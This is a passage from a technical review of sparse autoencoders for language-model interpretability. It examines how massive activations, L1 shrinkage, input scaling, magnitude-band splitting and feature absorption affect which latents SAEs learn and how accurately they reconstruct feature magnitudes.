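Delisle and Tan's fix, called bypass, removes PC1 before training and adds it back to the SAE's output. It resembles Makelov and colleagues' subtraction at α = 1. On long activations, the squared error outside PC1 fell from 247 to 106 in GPT-2 and from 21,004 to 2,506 in Qwen-2.5-7B.

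Over all tokens, the benefit was smaller. Error outside PC1 fell by 2.2% in GPT-2 and by 33.9% in Qwen, where tiles took up about 27 of the 64 slots even on ordinary tokens. In the other models it fell by between 0.8% and 4.9%. Occlusion by massive activations is therefore severe on a few tokens and, outside Qwen, mild on average. Ordinary explained variance barely reflects it. The standard Qwen SAEs explained 99.96% of the total variance but missed 33% of the variance outside PC1.

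Strength is only one factor. PC1 holds about 97% of the variance in both GPT-2 and Llama-3.1-8B, but 39.5% of Llama's top 50 latents had a match in another run, compared with 5.5% of GPT-2's. Llama's massive activations occur almost entirely on the first token, so its tiles rarely fire elsewhere and do less damage when removed. Leaving the first position out of the importance ranking raised GPT-2's match rate to 70% without retraining.

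#### Adding a penalty on magnitude

An L1 penalty does distinguish between the rows of the table, because only a perfectly aligned latent reaches the minimum total of a. Delisle and Tan added β times the sum of the activations to the TopK loss and trained five GPT-2 SAEs at each setting.

| β | Top 50 with a match in another run | Mean L0 | Variance outside PC1 left unexplained | Latents with alignment from 0.01 to 0.3 |
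|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6.4% | 64.00 | 13.94% | 65 |
| 0.03 | 14.8% | 63.97 | 13.89% | 97 |
| 0.1 | 52.1% | 63.80 | 13.87% | 461 |
| 0.3 | 94.9% | 63.47 | 13.87% | 1,307 |

Reproducibility rose greatly while sparsity and reconstruction hardly changed. When Delisle and Tan removed the PC1 component from matched pairs, the average cosine between the remainders still rose from 0.165 to 0.831, so the agreement isn't just due to all latents aligning more with PC1.

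However, the number of partly aligned latents, shown in the last column, rose twentyfold. It should have fallen if the penalty simply replaced tiles with one aligned latent. The proof covers a component on its own, but real activations also contain other features, and the most efficient description of the whole may mix them with PC1. The penalty clearly made different runs converge on the same mixtures.

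Another experiment ties the effect to the penalty on magnitude. Gated SAEs normally have no penalty on the parameters that set only a firing's strength. Adding a penalty to them, with β = 0.1, raised the matching rate in GPT-2 from 11% to 89%. Applying it only through the shared encoder gave a rate of 10%. Plain ReLU SAEs with L1 had matching rates between 95% and 100% in all eight models compared, which fits the explanation suggested earlier for L1's high MCC on widely spread SynthSAEBench data.

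The right penalty strength is hard to guess. In Pythia-1.4B, β = 0.1 raised the matching rate from 10% to 94%, but at β = 3 the SAE used only about 50 latents per input and left 27% of the variance outside PC1 unexplained, up from 23%. In GPT-2, β = 0.3 worked very well in one training setup but made nearly all latents stop firing in another.

Agreement between runs also doesn't prove that the latents are correct. In the earlier toy experiment with shapes and colors, L1 SAEs repeatedly learned combinations instead of the true features. The GPT-2 penalty did little for the weak features as a group. It cut the unexplained variance outside PC1 from 13.94% to 13.87%, while bypass without any penalty reached 13.67%.

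## Why does shrinkage fall hardest on weak firings?

An L1 penalty makes latents underestimate how strongly their features fire. In the simplest case, it subtracts the same amount from every firing, so a weak firing can lose most of its magnitude or disappear, while a strong one hardly changes.

### A fixed amount off every firing

The detection section gave the L1 solution for a feature whose direction is perpendicular to all the others. A firing of magnitude c comes out as c − λ/2, or as zero if c is below λ/2.

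The gap between c and f depends on how much the penalty rises with each further unit of f. That increase is always λ, however large f already is, so the gap is no larger for a strong firing than for a weak one, even though the total penalty on a firing of 10 is ten times the penalty on a firing of 1.

With λ = 1, every surviving firing loses 0.5:

| True magnitude c | Reported activation f | Share of the magnitude lost | Squared error |
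|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 9.5 | 5% | 0.25 |
| 1 | 0.5 | 50% | 0.25 |
| 0.4 | 0 | 100% | 0.16 |

The first firing was 10 times as strong as the second, but it is 19 times as strong in the SAE's reconstruction. The firing that vanished adds less squared error than either of the other two, so losing it barely lowers explained variance. *Improving Dictionary Learning with Gated Sparse Autoencoders* (Rajamanoharan, Conmy and colleagues, 2024) uses the middle row to illustrate shrinkage.

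Overlap between two latents' directions changes how much they shrink, but as long as both stay active, the shrinkage doesn't depend on how strongly the features fired. If the directions have a dot product of r, the L1 solution subtracts (λ/2)/(1 + r) from each activation. With λ = 1, that is 0.33 for r = 0.5 and 1.0 for r = −0.5.

A reported coefficient can differ from the λ in these formulas because many implementations average the squared error over the D dimensions of the activation instead of summing it. Averaging makes the error term D times smaller but leaves the penalty unchanged, so each firing loses D/2 times the coefficient. A coefficient of 0.002 reduces each firing by 0.51 in a model with 512 dimensions and by 4.1 in a model with 4,096.

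### Shrinkage in Pythia-70m

A 2024 experiment used that coefficient on Pythia-70m, a small language model with 512 dimensions. The experimenters trained an L1 SAE with 2,048 latents on the output of each of the model's six layers. The average ratio of reconstruction length to original activation length was between 0.84 and 0.89 in the first five layers and 0.995 in the last.

Short reconstructions don't prove shrinkage, though. Rajamanoharan and colleagues point out that an SAE that leaves something out will produce reconstructions that are too short on average, even if it has no bias. If activations average zero and an unbiased SAE explains 80% of the variance, the ratio of reconstruction length to activation length is about √0.8, or 0.89.

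The attempted repair helps separate the two causes, shrinkage and missing information. The experimenters gave each latent a multiplier, froze the encoder so that the same latents fired on the same inputs, and trained the multipliers and the decoder on squared error alone. The ratios in the first five layers rose to between 0.92 and 0.98. With no penalty in the loss, the remaining shortfall should mostly reflect missing information. By that reasoning, shrinkage caused about 45% to 80% of the original shortfall, depending on the layer.

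The repair improved the reconstructions only moderately, cutting squared error by 9% on average. The language model predicts text less well when an SAE's reconstruction replaces the real activation, and the repair undid 24% of that damage, measured by perplexity. Training the multipliers alone cut squared error by 6% and undid 16% of the damage. The experimenters also tried training parts of the encoder, but without a penalty, far more latents became active.

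The formula can be tested against the size of each latent's correction. If every firing loses the same amount, weak latents should need larger multipliers, but the amount added back should not depend on strength. In layer 5, the logarithm of a latent's average activation had a correlation of −0.71 with its multiplier and −0.08 with the amount added back, both as expected. However, the second correlation rose to 0.38 after controlling for how often the latent fired. The discrepancy was larger for frequency itself. Frequent latents needed larger multipliers, with a correlation of 0.79, although the formula predicts no relationship. The perpendicular case is evidently too simple for real activations, and the experimenters had no explanation for the relationship with frequency.

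*Feature Starvation as Geometric Instability in Sparse Autoencoders* (Chaudhry, Yano and Monod, 2026) reports larger losses on the same language model. Its plain L1 SAEs lost up to about 25% of magnitude at an L0 of about 22. If this figure also compares lengths, part of the loss is the ordinary effect of missing information. The paper's TopK SAEs explained 68% of the variance at an L0 of 16 and 76% at 32, and unbiased SAEs that explained that much would still lose 13% to 18% of length. Similarly, the TopK SAEs' ratio of 0.954 at an L0 of 128 is no evidence of shrinkage, because they explained 90.4% of the variance and an unbiased SAE that explained as much would score about 0.951.

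### What a test with one magnitude hides

If a feature always has magnitude 1 when it fires and the SAE always outputs 0.5, doubling the latent's output corrects the error. A test with binary features can therefore make shrinkage look like a harmless change of scale.

No multiplier works when the magnitudes vary. Take a feature with exponential magnitudes averaging 1, again with λ = 1. The multiplier that minimizes squared error is 1.25, and it has this effect:

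| True magnitude | Reported | After multiplying by 1.25 | Remaining error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 0 | 0 | −100% |
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.63 | −38% |
| 2.5 | 2 | 2.5 | none |
| 5 | 4.5 | 5.63 | +13% |

Strong firings influence squared error the most, so the multiplier that minimizes it mainly fits them. It leaves weak firings too low and raises the strongest ones above their true values. Multiplying every firing by the same number also preserves their ratios, so the recovered values for true firings of 5 and 1 still have a ratio of 9, as they did before the repair. The Pythia-70m repair likewise can correct differences between latents but not the distortion within one latent.

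The usual measure of shrinkage has the same blind spot. Rajamanoharan and colleagues define the relative reconstruction bias γ as

γ = (mean squared length of the reconstruction) / (mean dot product of reconstruction and activation)

γ is the single number that minimizes squared error when every reconstruction is divided by it. A value of 1 means no bias, and a lower value means shrinkage. Unlike the plain length ratio, γ stays at 1 for an SAE that is incomplete but unbiased. On the neurons of a one-layer language model, γ fell further below 1 for L1 SAEs as λ rose, but stayed close to 1 for Gated SAEs.

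The exponential feature in the table and a binary feature that always fires at 2.5 both have a γ of 0.8. But the SAE misses 39% of the exponential feature's firings and none of the binary feature's, and a single multiplier would fully correct only the binary feature's activations.

*Measuring Progress in Dictionary Learning for Language Model Interpretability* (2024) reports a γ of about 0.98 for chess and 0.80 for Othello, and suggests that the models or the data may account for the difference. Under the formula, smaller magnitudes in Othello could produce this difference, because the same subtraction removes a larger share of a smaller magnitude. But we can't tell from the formula whether the loss in Othello falls evenly on all firings or mostly on weak ones.

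### Interference distorts magnitudes too

Even without a penalty, the best estimate of a firing's magnitude is usually not the raw reading. Suppose a feature's magnitude has mean μ and standard deviation σ, and a latent reads c plus interference with standard deviation s. If we know that the feature fired, the straight line with the lowest squared error is

estimate = μ + slope × (reading − μ), where slope = σ² / (σ² + s²)

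This result comes from a calculation rather than measurements on trained SAEs. It assumes that the latent reads along the true direction d, that the interference averages zero and is unrelated to c, and that the line is fitted only to inputs where the feature fired. Statisticians call this effect regression dilution, in which noise in a regression's input flattens the fitted line.

The best slope depends on how much of the variation in the readings comes from the feature's magnitude. A binary feature has the same magnitude whenever it fires, so its best slope is zero and the latent should output the same value each time. The following cases all use s = 1.

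| Magnitudes | σ | Best slope | Average estimate for a firing at half the mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Binary, always 4.8 | 0 | 0 | no such firings |
| SynthSAEBench, typical feature with mean 4.8 | 0.58 | 0.25 | 4.2 (true value 2.4) |
| Uniform from 0 to 8 | 2.31 | 0.84 | 2.3 (true value 2) |
| Exponential with mean 3.4 | 3.4 | 0.92 | 1.8 (true value 1.7) |

A binary test therefore doesn't show what slope an encoder needs on real data, and the SynthSAEBench defaults are not much better. An encoder tuned to those defaults would discard three quarters of any real difference in strength, but when magnitudes vary widely, an encoder should keep nearly all of that difference.

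The flattening pulls weak firings up towards the mean, while the L1 penalty pushes them down. An SAE could show both effects, and an average over all firings could hide them.

A plain ReLU latent can't follow the ideal line on narrow data. With a slope of 0.25 and a mean of 4.8, the line requires an encoder bias of +3.6, which would keep the latent active on almost every input. If the latent must stay off for readings below 3.5 and still be correct at 4.8, it needs a slope of 3.7. Firings at 4.2 and 5.4 would then come out at about 2.6 and 7.0. Narrow magnitudes call for a flat response, but with a ReLU the need to block interference produces a steep one. (An SAE with a separate threshold avoids this conflict.)

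A cut-off introduces a further bias, because weak firings pass it mainly when interference raises their readings. With s = 1 and a threshold of 3, a latent that passes readings through unchanged detects 16% of firings at magnitude 2. The detected firings have an average reading of 3.5, but the average output over all firings at magnitude 2, including the missed ones, is only 0.56. Weak firings can therefore look overestimated or underestimated depending on whether the average includes the misses, so a plot of f against c should show detected and missed firings separately.

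Interference between features can also cancel their magnitudes. *On the Limits of Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) argues that this is a separate cause of shrinkage. In its example, two features with true values of 1.0 and 0.8 are recovered as 0.2 and 0, while a third feature without interference keeps its full value. Two features pointing in opposite directions would produce these numbers, because the activation contains only the difference between them. Each feature loses 0.8, which again is enough to eliminate only the weaker one. Changing the penalty would not restore either value.

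### Refitting the active latents

A more direct test for shrinkage is to check whether different activation sizes would have given a better reconstruction. The researcher runs the encoder, records which latents are active, and searches for the non-negative sizes of those latents that minimize squared error, keeping the decoder fixed and all other latents off. In the perpendicular case with λ = 1, this turns 9.5 back into 10 and 0.5 back into 1. The firing at 0.4 remains at zero because its latent was not active.

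Gao and colleagues applied the refitting test to language-model activations in 2024. Refitting tended to raise the activations in ReLU SAEs trained with L1, while the changes in TopK SAEs were smaller and had no consistent direction. Reconstruction improved in both, but the refitted ReLU SAEs still did worse than the TopK SAEs, so activation size explained only part of the gap.

*From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation*, from July 2026, repeats the test on a toy network that compresses 32 features into 8 dimensions. The network represents 22 of the features well and drops the rest. Each feature fires on 5% of inputs, with a magnitude drawn uniformly from 0 to 1. At a similar L0, the two types of SAE compared as follows:

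| SAE | L0 | Fall in squared error after refitting | Change in mean activation |
|---|---|---|---|
| L1 | 4.23 | 91.2% | +22.5% |
| TopK | 4.00 | 64.8% | −0.05% |

The contrast in the last column is strong evidence that the L1 penalty biases activations downwards and TopK does not. TopK's activations still contained large errors, since correcting them removed almost two thirds of the squared error, but the upward and downward corrections canceled out.

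The 22.5% figure does not measure how much the L1 SAE underestimated the true features. The 22 represented features produce only about 1.1 firings per input, while both SAEs had around four active latents, so several latents must often have shared one firing or fitted residual error. Refitting four latent sizes in an eight-dimensional space can remove a lot of error without bringing any single latent closer to a true magnitude.

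If we apply the percentages to the average errors in the same comparison, the refitted L1 SAE has a lower squared error than TopK, about 0.0013 against 0.0037. Gao and colleagues found the reverse on language models. One possible reason is that L1 lets inputs with many active features use more latents while TopK always uses four, which may matter more in such a small space.

Both tests give only the average change, not how the change varies with strength. If the mean activation is 0.5, adding 0.1 to every activation produces the same average as raising every activation by 20%, but only the first would support the formula. The toy network would be a good place to check this, because its true magnitudes vary and the experimenter knows them.

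Rajamanoharan and colleagues tried a permanent correction instead of refitting each input separately. They froze a trained L1 SAE and learned a multiplier and a shift for each latent, which they used only to estimate its magnitude. Unlike the multipliers in the Pythia-70m repair, a shift can undo a constant subtraction at every magnitude. The correction removed the average shrinkage but gave only a small part of the improvement in reconstruction seen with Gated SAEs.

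*Improving Dictionary Learning with Gated Sparse Autoencoders* concludes that Gated SAEs also learn encoder and decoder directions that are better for reconstructing activations with few latents. Correcting the magnitudes after training is therefore not a full substitute for training without the bias. The finding concerns reconstruction, so it doesn't contradict the high MCC of L1 SAEs on widely spread synthetic data.

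### How the scale of the inputs changes the penalty

Because L1 subtracts a fixed amount, its effect depends on the units of the activations. A typical SynthSAEBench firing of 4.8 loses about 10% when λ = 1. If we first divide all activations by their typical length of 28, the same firing has a magnitude of 0.17, and λ = 1 would reduce it to zero. Dividing λ by 28 as well restores the original 10% loss.

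Using one λ for several layers of a language model causes trouble because activation lengths differ greatly between layers, so the same penalty is heavy in one layer and light in another. In one set of training runs with a shared λ, L0 was on the order of 10 in some layers and 100 in others. Layers with longer activations tended to have more active latents, although the relationship was noisy.

*Gemma Scope* (2024), a collection of SAEs for Google's Gemma 2 models, divides all activations from a given place in the network by a single number, chosen so that their mean squared length is 1. Settings such as λ then transfer better between layers. After training, the researchers fold the factor back into the SAE's weights so that users can feed in raw activations. Dividing by a common factor doesn't change the ratios between firings, either within a feature or between features.

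Massive activations can distort this scaling. Delisle and Tan's figures for GPT-2, described in the previous section, imply a length of roughly 3,000 on 1.4% of tokens, compared with about 64 for the rest of a typical activation. The root-mean-square length is then about 360, so after scaling, an ordinary token has a length of 0.18 instead of 1. A λ chosen for inputs of length 1 would remove a share of each ordinary firing more than five times as large as intended. Dividing by the mean length, about 105, would only reduce the problem. *Gemma Scope* leaves out the special token at the start of each text, which helps in models whose massive activations occur mainly there.

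The alternative is to rescale each token separately. Gao and colleagues scale all inputs to length 1, and Chaudhry and colleagues scale them to length √D. *ScopeSAE* (2026), which trains one SAE on activations from many layers, subtracts the mean of each token's coordinates and divides by their standard deviation. It also divides the squared error by the squared length of the normalized input, so that no token dominates because of its size.

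Rescaling each token changes its firing magnitudes. Two SynthSAEBench activations of length 23 and 33 might both contain a firing of 4. After scaling to √768, or 27.7, the firing becomes 4.8 in the shorter activation and 3.4 in the longer one. With λ = 1, the penalty removes the equivalent of 0.42 from the original magnitudes in the shorter activation and 0.60 in the longer one. A firing of 0.5 would therefore stay above zero in the shorter activation but shrink to zero in the longer one.

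Scaling every token to length √D is partly an advantage for detection. Interference has a standard deviation, s, of about the activation's length divided by √D, so scaling makes s about 1 everywhere, and a fixed threshold gives a similar false-alarm rate on long and short activations. The exception is a token whose length comes mostly from one very large component. On such a GPT-2 token, with length 3,000, scaling shrinks an ordinary firing of 5 to about 0.05, which even a mild L1 penalty would remove.

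Per-token scaling also affects what a synthetic test measures. Lengths in SynthSAEBench vary by about 18% around their mean, so after scaling, a feature that the generator always fires at the same strength would reach the SAE with a coefficient of variation of roughly 0.18, compared with 0.13 for a typical feature in the benchmark's settings. Magnitudes used for scoring would need the same rescaling, or comparing f with c would count the effect of normalization as SAE error.

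## When does one feature split into several latents by magnitude?

In magnitude-band splitting, an SAE uses one latent for a feature's weak firings and another for its strong ones, with both latents pointing in the same direction. For a sarcasm feature, one latent would respond to dry asides and the other to open mockery. The usual losses don't penalize this splitting, but standard encoders can produce it only in limited forms, and the evidence from language models is indirect.

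Splitting by meaning is much better documented. *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* (2025) moved latents between small and large SAEs and found that the large ones contain finer-grained versions of the small ones' latents, as well as entirely new ones. A latent for base64 text, for example, can give way to separate latents for its digits and its letters. What matters there is the content of the text, whereas magnitude bands would divide firings that differ only in strength. (The latents that share a massive activation in GPT-2 are different again, because many of them fire at once.)

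### Dividing the firings costs nothing

In Suvorikova and colleagues' simple model of splitting, several latents with the same decoder direction replace a single latent with activation z. Each outputs z on its own share of the inputs and zero elsewhere. Whenever the feature fires, exactly one replacement is active, with the activation the original would have had, so the reconstruction, L0 and L1 are unchanged.

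The shares can follow any rule. In one proof, Suvorikova and colleagues divide them by magnitude, with one latent for firings up to 2 and another for firings above 2. They use this pair to show that two latents can have identical directions and never fire together. If the feature's magnitudes are exponential with a mean of 1, the two latents compare as follows:

| Latent | Share of firings | Share of energy | Activation similarity to the undivided latent | F1 for the feature |
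|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fires up to 2 | 86% | 32% | 0.57 | 0.93 |
| Fires above 2 | 14% | 68% | 0.82 | 0.24 |

In this model, activation similarity equals the square root of the latent's share of the energy. It is higher for the strong-firing latent, while F1 is higher for the weak-firing one. MCC can't detect the split because either latent matches the true direction perfectly.

The extra latent could represent another feature instead, so an ideal SAE would split a feature this way only when it had latents to spare.

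Training may not split a feature by magnitude even when spare latents are available. Dorrell (2026), in *How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries*, asked whether a small cluster of very strong values might need its own latent. It doesn't for data on a single line under an L1 penalty, because two latents, one for each side of the bias, always reach the lowest possible loss. Solutions that divide the firings among more latents are equally good, but when Dorrell ran gradient descent with ten latents, only two became active. The analysis doesn't explain why. That experiment optimized the activations directly, without an encoder, so it doesn't establish what an SAE would do.

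### What a ReLU latent can isolate

Most of these divisions are impossible for a ReLU encoder. If only one feature varies, a latent's pre-activation is a straight-line function of its magnitude:

u = (w · d)c + e

If w · d is positive, the latent's pre-activation u rises with the feature's magnitude c, so a latent that fires at c = 1 also fires at 2 and 20. If w · d is negative, the latent can turn off at large magnitudes, but u is then highest at c = 0, so the latent also fires whenever the feature is absent. A ReLU latent therefore can't fire only for magnitudes above zero and up to 2. JumpReLU has the same limit because it compares the same u with a threshold.

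*Projecting Assumptions* (2025) found that SAEs have trouble isolating a concept when no flat boundary separates it from the rest of the data. A middle range of a feature's magnitudes is a simple case of this problem, because other points lie on both sides of it. The paper's alternative encoder uses distances, which might in principle be able to isolate such a range.

ReLU latents can form nested bands, where one latent fires at every detectable magnitude and a second joins it when the feature is strong. An L1 penalty depends only on their total activation, so splitting that total between two latents doesn't increase the penalty. The split does raise the loss slightly, because the total response bends upwards where the second latent switches on. With λ = 1 and no interference, the best total response to a feature of magnitude c is c − 0.5. Suppose the first latent outputs 0.9(c − 0.5) and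 the second adds 0.2(c − 2) when c is above 2. The total matches the best response at c = 3.5 and is off by 0.15 at c = 2 and c = 5, which adds about 0.02 to the loss at each of those two magnitudes. Under an L0 penalty with λ = 1, the second latent would add 1 to the loss whenever c is above 2.

A second latent is more useful if it bends the response downwards. The first section described a latent with w = 1.5d and a bias of −1, which reconstructs a firing of 4 as 5 and a firing of 6 as 8. A second latent with decoder direction −d could switch on at 2 and output 0.5(c − 2), which would subtract 1 and 2 from those reconstructions and make both exact. At a magnitude of 6, this removes a squared error of 4 and adds a penalty of 2λ under L1 or λ under L0. The second latent would activate only when the feature fires strongly, but its direction would be the opposite of the feature's.

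#### Features that are nearly always on

Dorrell's analysis predicts one kind of split by magnitude. When λ is small, the best bias for data on a line is the median. If a feature fires on fewer than half of the inputs, the median is zero and one latent is enough. If it fires on more than half, the median is positive, and two latents with opposite directions cover the magnitudes above and below it.

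An L1 penalty can favor splitting a feature that is absent from 20% of inputs and otherwise has an exponentially distributed magnitude c with a mean of 1. The median of c over all inputs, counting absences as zero, is 0.47. One latent points along the feature's direction d and outputs c − 0.47 when c is above the median. The other points along −d and outputs 0.47 − c when c is below the median, so its output is largest when the feature is absent. Their average total activation is 0.67, compared with 0.80 for a single latent, so the pair has a lower L1 penalty. Anyone using the first latent to detect the feature would miss 37% of the feature's firings.

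Dorrell confirmed the change from one latent to two in simulation. This change could also explain the pairs of frequently active latents with opposite directions that earlier researchers found in SAEs trained on Gemma 2. But those pairs may not be magnitude bands. A direction with a different meaning at each end, such as formal and informal, would also produce a pair, and would count as two features.

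### Latents that swap places under TopK

TopK makes latents compete, so it can create bands that a separate cut-off for each latent cannot. Suppose latents A and B share a decoder direction, k = 1 and no other feature is active:

| True magnitude | A reads 0.8c + 0.4 | B reads 1.2c − 0.8 | Active latent | Error of its output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.2 | 0.4 | A | +0.2 |
| 2 | 2.0 | 1.6 | A | 0 |
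| 3 | 2.8 | 2.8 | tie | −0.2 |
| 4 | 3.6 | 4.0 | B | 0 |
| 5 | 4.4 | 5.2 | B | +0.2 |

A's reading keeps rising with magnitude, but above magnitude 3, B's reading is higher and the TopK rule switches A off. A single latent with slope 1 and no bias would be exact at every magnitude, so the pair has no advantage on clean data, but it could have one when there is interference. The section on shrinkage found that a flat response works best for tightly clustered magnitudes and a steep response for widely spread ones. A flat A and a steep B would therefore suit a feature with a tight cluster of weak firings and a broad range of strong ones.

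The pair of latents works only when other features reliably fill the remaining top-k slots. If k = 2 and nothing else is active, both latents fire, and a firing of magnitude 4 is reconstructed as 7.6. BatchTopK is even less likely to stop both from firing, because its cut-off applies to the whole batch and both usually pass it. These results come from a calculation, and no trained SAE has been shown to contain such a pair.

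### When weak and strong firings look different

If a feature's direction changes as it gets stronger, two latents can reconstruct its firings better than one. Suppose strong firings are tilted 20 degrees from weak ones. A latent aligned with the weak firings leaves a squared error of 11.7 on a strong firing of magnitude 10, while a latent aligned with the strong firings leaves only 0.12 on a weak firing of magnitude 1. A single latent would therefore mostly fit the strong firings, and adding a second would reduce the error only slightly unless the weak firings were very common.

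Dorrell reaches a related conclusion for dictionaries with unlimited latents. Under an L1 penalty, an optimal solution assigns one latent to each ray that starts at the bias and passes through data. Activations of every magnitude along a ray share its latent, so extra latents divide the data by direction. On a two-dimensional, cross-shaped dataset, only four of 30 available latents became active, one for each arm.

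Varying magnitudes interfere with this kind of splitting when the encoder is a ReLU. The SAEs that Michaud and colleagues trained soon stopped gaining from extra latents when a feature's points varied in their distance from the origin. This may be because the range of directions a ReLU latent covers depends on magnitude. A latent that fires when its reading exceeds 0.9 covers 26 degrees on either side of its direction at a distance of 1 and 63 degrees at a distance of 2, but never fires at 0.5. No single bias gives it this narrow arc at every distance.

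A ReLU encoder can also isolate a middle range of magnitudes if the feature follows a curved path, because a flat boundary can cut off any stretch of an arc. In Llama-3.1-8B, *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* (2026) found latents that each respond to a restricted region of a curved concept. These regions would be magnitude bands if the curve followed the feature's strength, but the result doesn't show that any of the curves do.

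Another feature can create the same effect. Suppose a parent always fires at 2 and a perpendicular child varies in strength. As seen from the bias, the combined activation points 27 degrees away from the parent when the child is at 1, and 72 degrees away when it is at 6. An L1 SAE with plenty of spare latents could save activation by using one latent for "parent with weak child" and another for "parent with strong child". The encoder can build the first of these, for example with

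u = c_p − 0.5c_c − 1

where c_p and c_c are the parent's and child's magnitudes. The latent fires when the parent is at 2 and the child is below 2, and stays off when the parent is absent. (It also fires when the child is absent.) The parent provides the signal that the child's magnitude alone could not.

Context can help in the same way. If the network has a separate direction for whether a topic is the subject of the sentence or only mentioned in passing, two latents can use that context to divide the topic feature's strong and weak firings. Their magnitude histograms would look like bands, even though the latents are split by meaning. Suvorikova and colleagues' model covers both cases without distinguishing between them. To tell them apart, a researcher would have to compare weak and strong firings within the same context.

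### Absorption and partial absorption

Work on absorption provides the clearest experimental case of a latent switching on at a particular magnitude. In absorption, a specific feature's latent also represents the general feature that fires with it, so the general feature's own latent stays off. *A is for Absorption* (2024) describes a general latent for tokens that start with S, which fires on many of them but not on "short", where a latent for that word fires instead. The "short" latent has about a fifth of the general latent's cosine similarity with the starts-with-S direction, but it fires about five times as strongly, so it contributes a similar amount of that direction.

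In their idealized version, Suvorikova and colleagues assume that the two magnitudes keep a fixed ratio when both features fire. One latent can then represent both features exactly, as in the earlier parent-child example. When both magnitudes are 1, that latent has an activation of 1.41, while two separate latents would have a total activation of 2.

A toy experiment from 2024 tested both fixed and varying ratios. It used four perpendicular features and an L1 SAE with four latents. The parent fired on 25% of inputs, and the child fired on 5%, always with the parent. With every magnitude fixed at 1, the child's latent output 1.42 when both features fired, and the parent's latent output nothing. The experimenters then gave the parent's magnitude a standard deviation of 0.1. With the child at 1, the latents now behaved as follows:

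| Parent's true magnitude | Child's latent | Parent's latent |
|---|---|---|
| 1.00 | 1.37 | 0.20 |
| 0.90 | 1.37 | 0.10 |
| 0.75 | 1.37 | 0 |

The researchers called this partial absorption. The child's latent supplies a fixed amount of the parent's direction, and the parent's latent adds a correction when the parent is strong enough. Judging by these three rows, the parent's latent switches on when the parent's magnitude is about 0.8. When both magnitudes are 1, the total activation is 1.57, less than the total of 2 with separate latents.

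Partial absorption produces a nested magnitude band, but the band depends on whether the child feature fires. When the parent fired alone at 1, its latent output 1.14, compared with 0.20 when the child fired too. A histogram of that latent would have two peaks, even though the parent's true magnitudes cluster tightly around 1. Partial absorption could therefore also explain the multi-peaked activations that Gao and colleagues observed in language models.

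An L0 penalty should make these corrections rarer, because it adds the full λ to the loss for even a small one. This prediction follows from the loss functions and wasn't tested in the toy experiment, which used only L1.

Absorption can occur even when the child sometimes fires without the parent. In another version, where 5% of the child's firings occurred alone, the parent's latent fell from 1.00 to 0.61 when the child also fired under a weak penalty, and to zero when the penalty was four times as strong. Forcing the encoder and decoder to use the same weights removed absorption from the fully nested toy data. This also worked in a version with ten features in nine dimensions, though reconstruction was no longer perfect.

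Dorrell later gave a more general reason for absorption under L1. If one latent fires only when another is active, and their directions differ, the dictionary cannot be at an optimum. Absorption avoids this by making the two latents fire on different inputs. However, training doesn't always produce absorption. In *A Dominant Diffuse Phase in the Sparse Autoencoder Phase Diagram* (2026), none of 200 toy SAEs merged nested features, even when every feature belonged to a nested pair. But those SAEs matched only 0.42% of the true features and had about ten times too many active latents, so the result is weak evidence about whether SAEs that work would merge nested features.

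### Splitting when the magnitude is constant

One feature can occupy many latents even when its magnitude doesn't vary. In Makelov and colleagues' study of names in GPT-2, the SAEs used ten or more latents for word order. Each latent fired on a small group of prompts with the same word order, and these groups hardly overlapped and had no clear meaning. Makelov and colleagues call this over-splitting. Overfitting doesn't fully explain it, because SAEs trained from different random seeds or on different data learned similar latents more often than chance would predict.

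Makelov and colleagues reproduced the effect with artificial activations in 100 dimensions. Each activation was either +μ or −μ, where μ has length 2, plus random noise with a standard deviation of 1 in every dimension. The intended solution has two latents, one along μ and one along −μ. They compared the best SAE of that kind with one whose 1,000 latents had random directions. The random SAE had a lower total loss across the range of L1 penalties they examined. The SAEs they trained with many latents also used many of them.

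This happens because the noise contributes 100 to the average squared length of an activation, while the feature contributes 4. Two latents along ±μ cannot reconstruct any of the noise in the other 99 dimensions, while 1,000 latents can each fit some of it. The experiment shows that an SAE may split a feature of constant magnitude when activations contain a lot of other variation.

Magnitude could still play a role, because the noise also has a component along μ, so readings in that direction have a mean of 2 and a standard deviation of 1. Its influence would be minor, since this is one dimension of variation against 99 others. For the real SAEs, plotting the magnitude of the word-order signal for each of the ten or more latents would show whether their groups correspond to magnitude bands. Makelov and colleagues treated word order as binary and did not report such a plot.

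### Looking for bands in language models

No one seems to have reported magnitude bands in a language-model SAE, apart from the ambiguous opposite pairs in Gemma 2. Some published measurements come close to testing for such bands.

Dorrell tested about 14 million ordered pairs of latents, covering 3,700 frequently active latents in an L1 SAE trained on GPT-2 Small. A pair fails the test if one latent fires only when the other is active and their directions are not identical. No pair failed on text like the training data. Latents with strictly nested magnitude bands would have failed, because two trained directions are almost never identical, so this SAE apparently had none among its frequent latents.

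The test could easily miss less tidy bands. Two latents with nearly the same direction can pass if the second fires without the first on even a single token, and latents that never fire together also pass. The frequency limit excludes many candidates too. For an exponential feature that fires on 1% of tokens, a latent for firings above twice the mean would be active on only 0.14% of tokens, below the test's minimum of 0.5%. Lowering the minimum to 0.2% still produced no failures, but it would still have excluded that latent.

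Suvorikova and colleagues found a pair of latents that resembles their splitting model, one in each of two SAEs trained on TinyStories-1M from different random seeds. Both latents respond to words such as "mom", "dad" and "my". The paper's method for matching activation energy assigned almost all of the first latent's energy to the second latent, but this made up only 55% of the second latent's total. The first SAE may therefore use several latents for what the second represents with one. The split could be by word, context or strength, and the energy figures are compatible with all three.

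A direct search for this kind of splitting would start with pairs of latents in one SAE that have nearly identical decoder directions but rarely fire together. The researcher would project the activations onto the shared direction and compare the ranges where each latent fires. Repeating the comparison in matched contexts would then show whether magnitude separates the two latents. The projection is necessary because a latent's own output can misstate the feature's magnitude. In the partial absorption experiment, the same true magnitude of 1 came out as 1.14 on one input and 0.20 on another.

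## Which penalties and activation functions cope with a wide spread?

Most SAE designs since L1 are meant to switch off latents that respond only to interference without shrinking the firings that remain. This largely works for firings well above the detection threshold. But a penalty on magnitude also seems to help SAEs find the right directions, so removing it may make the learned directions less accurate.

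### What each penalty takes from a firing

Suppose a feature's direction is perpendicular to all the others, and the SAE uses some smooth penalty φ(f) in place of L1. The best activation for a firing of magnitude c minimizes (c − f)² + λφ(f). Setting the derivative to zero gives

c − f = λφ′(f)/2

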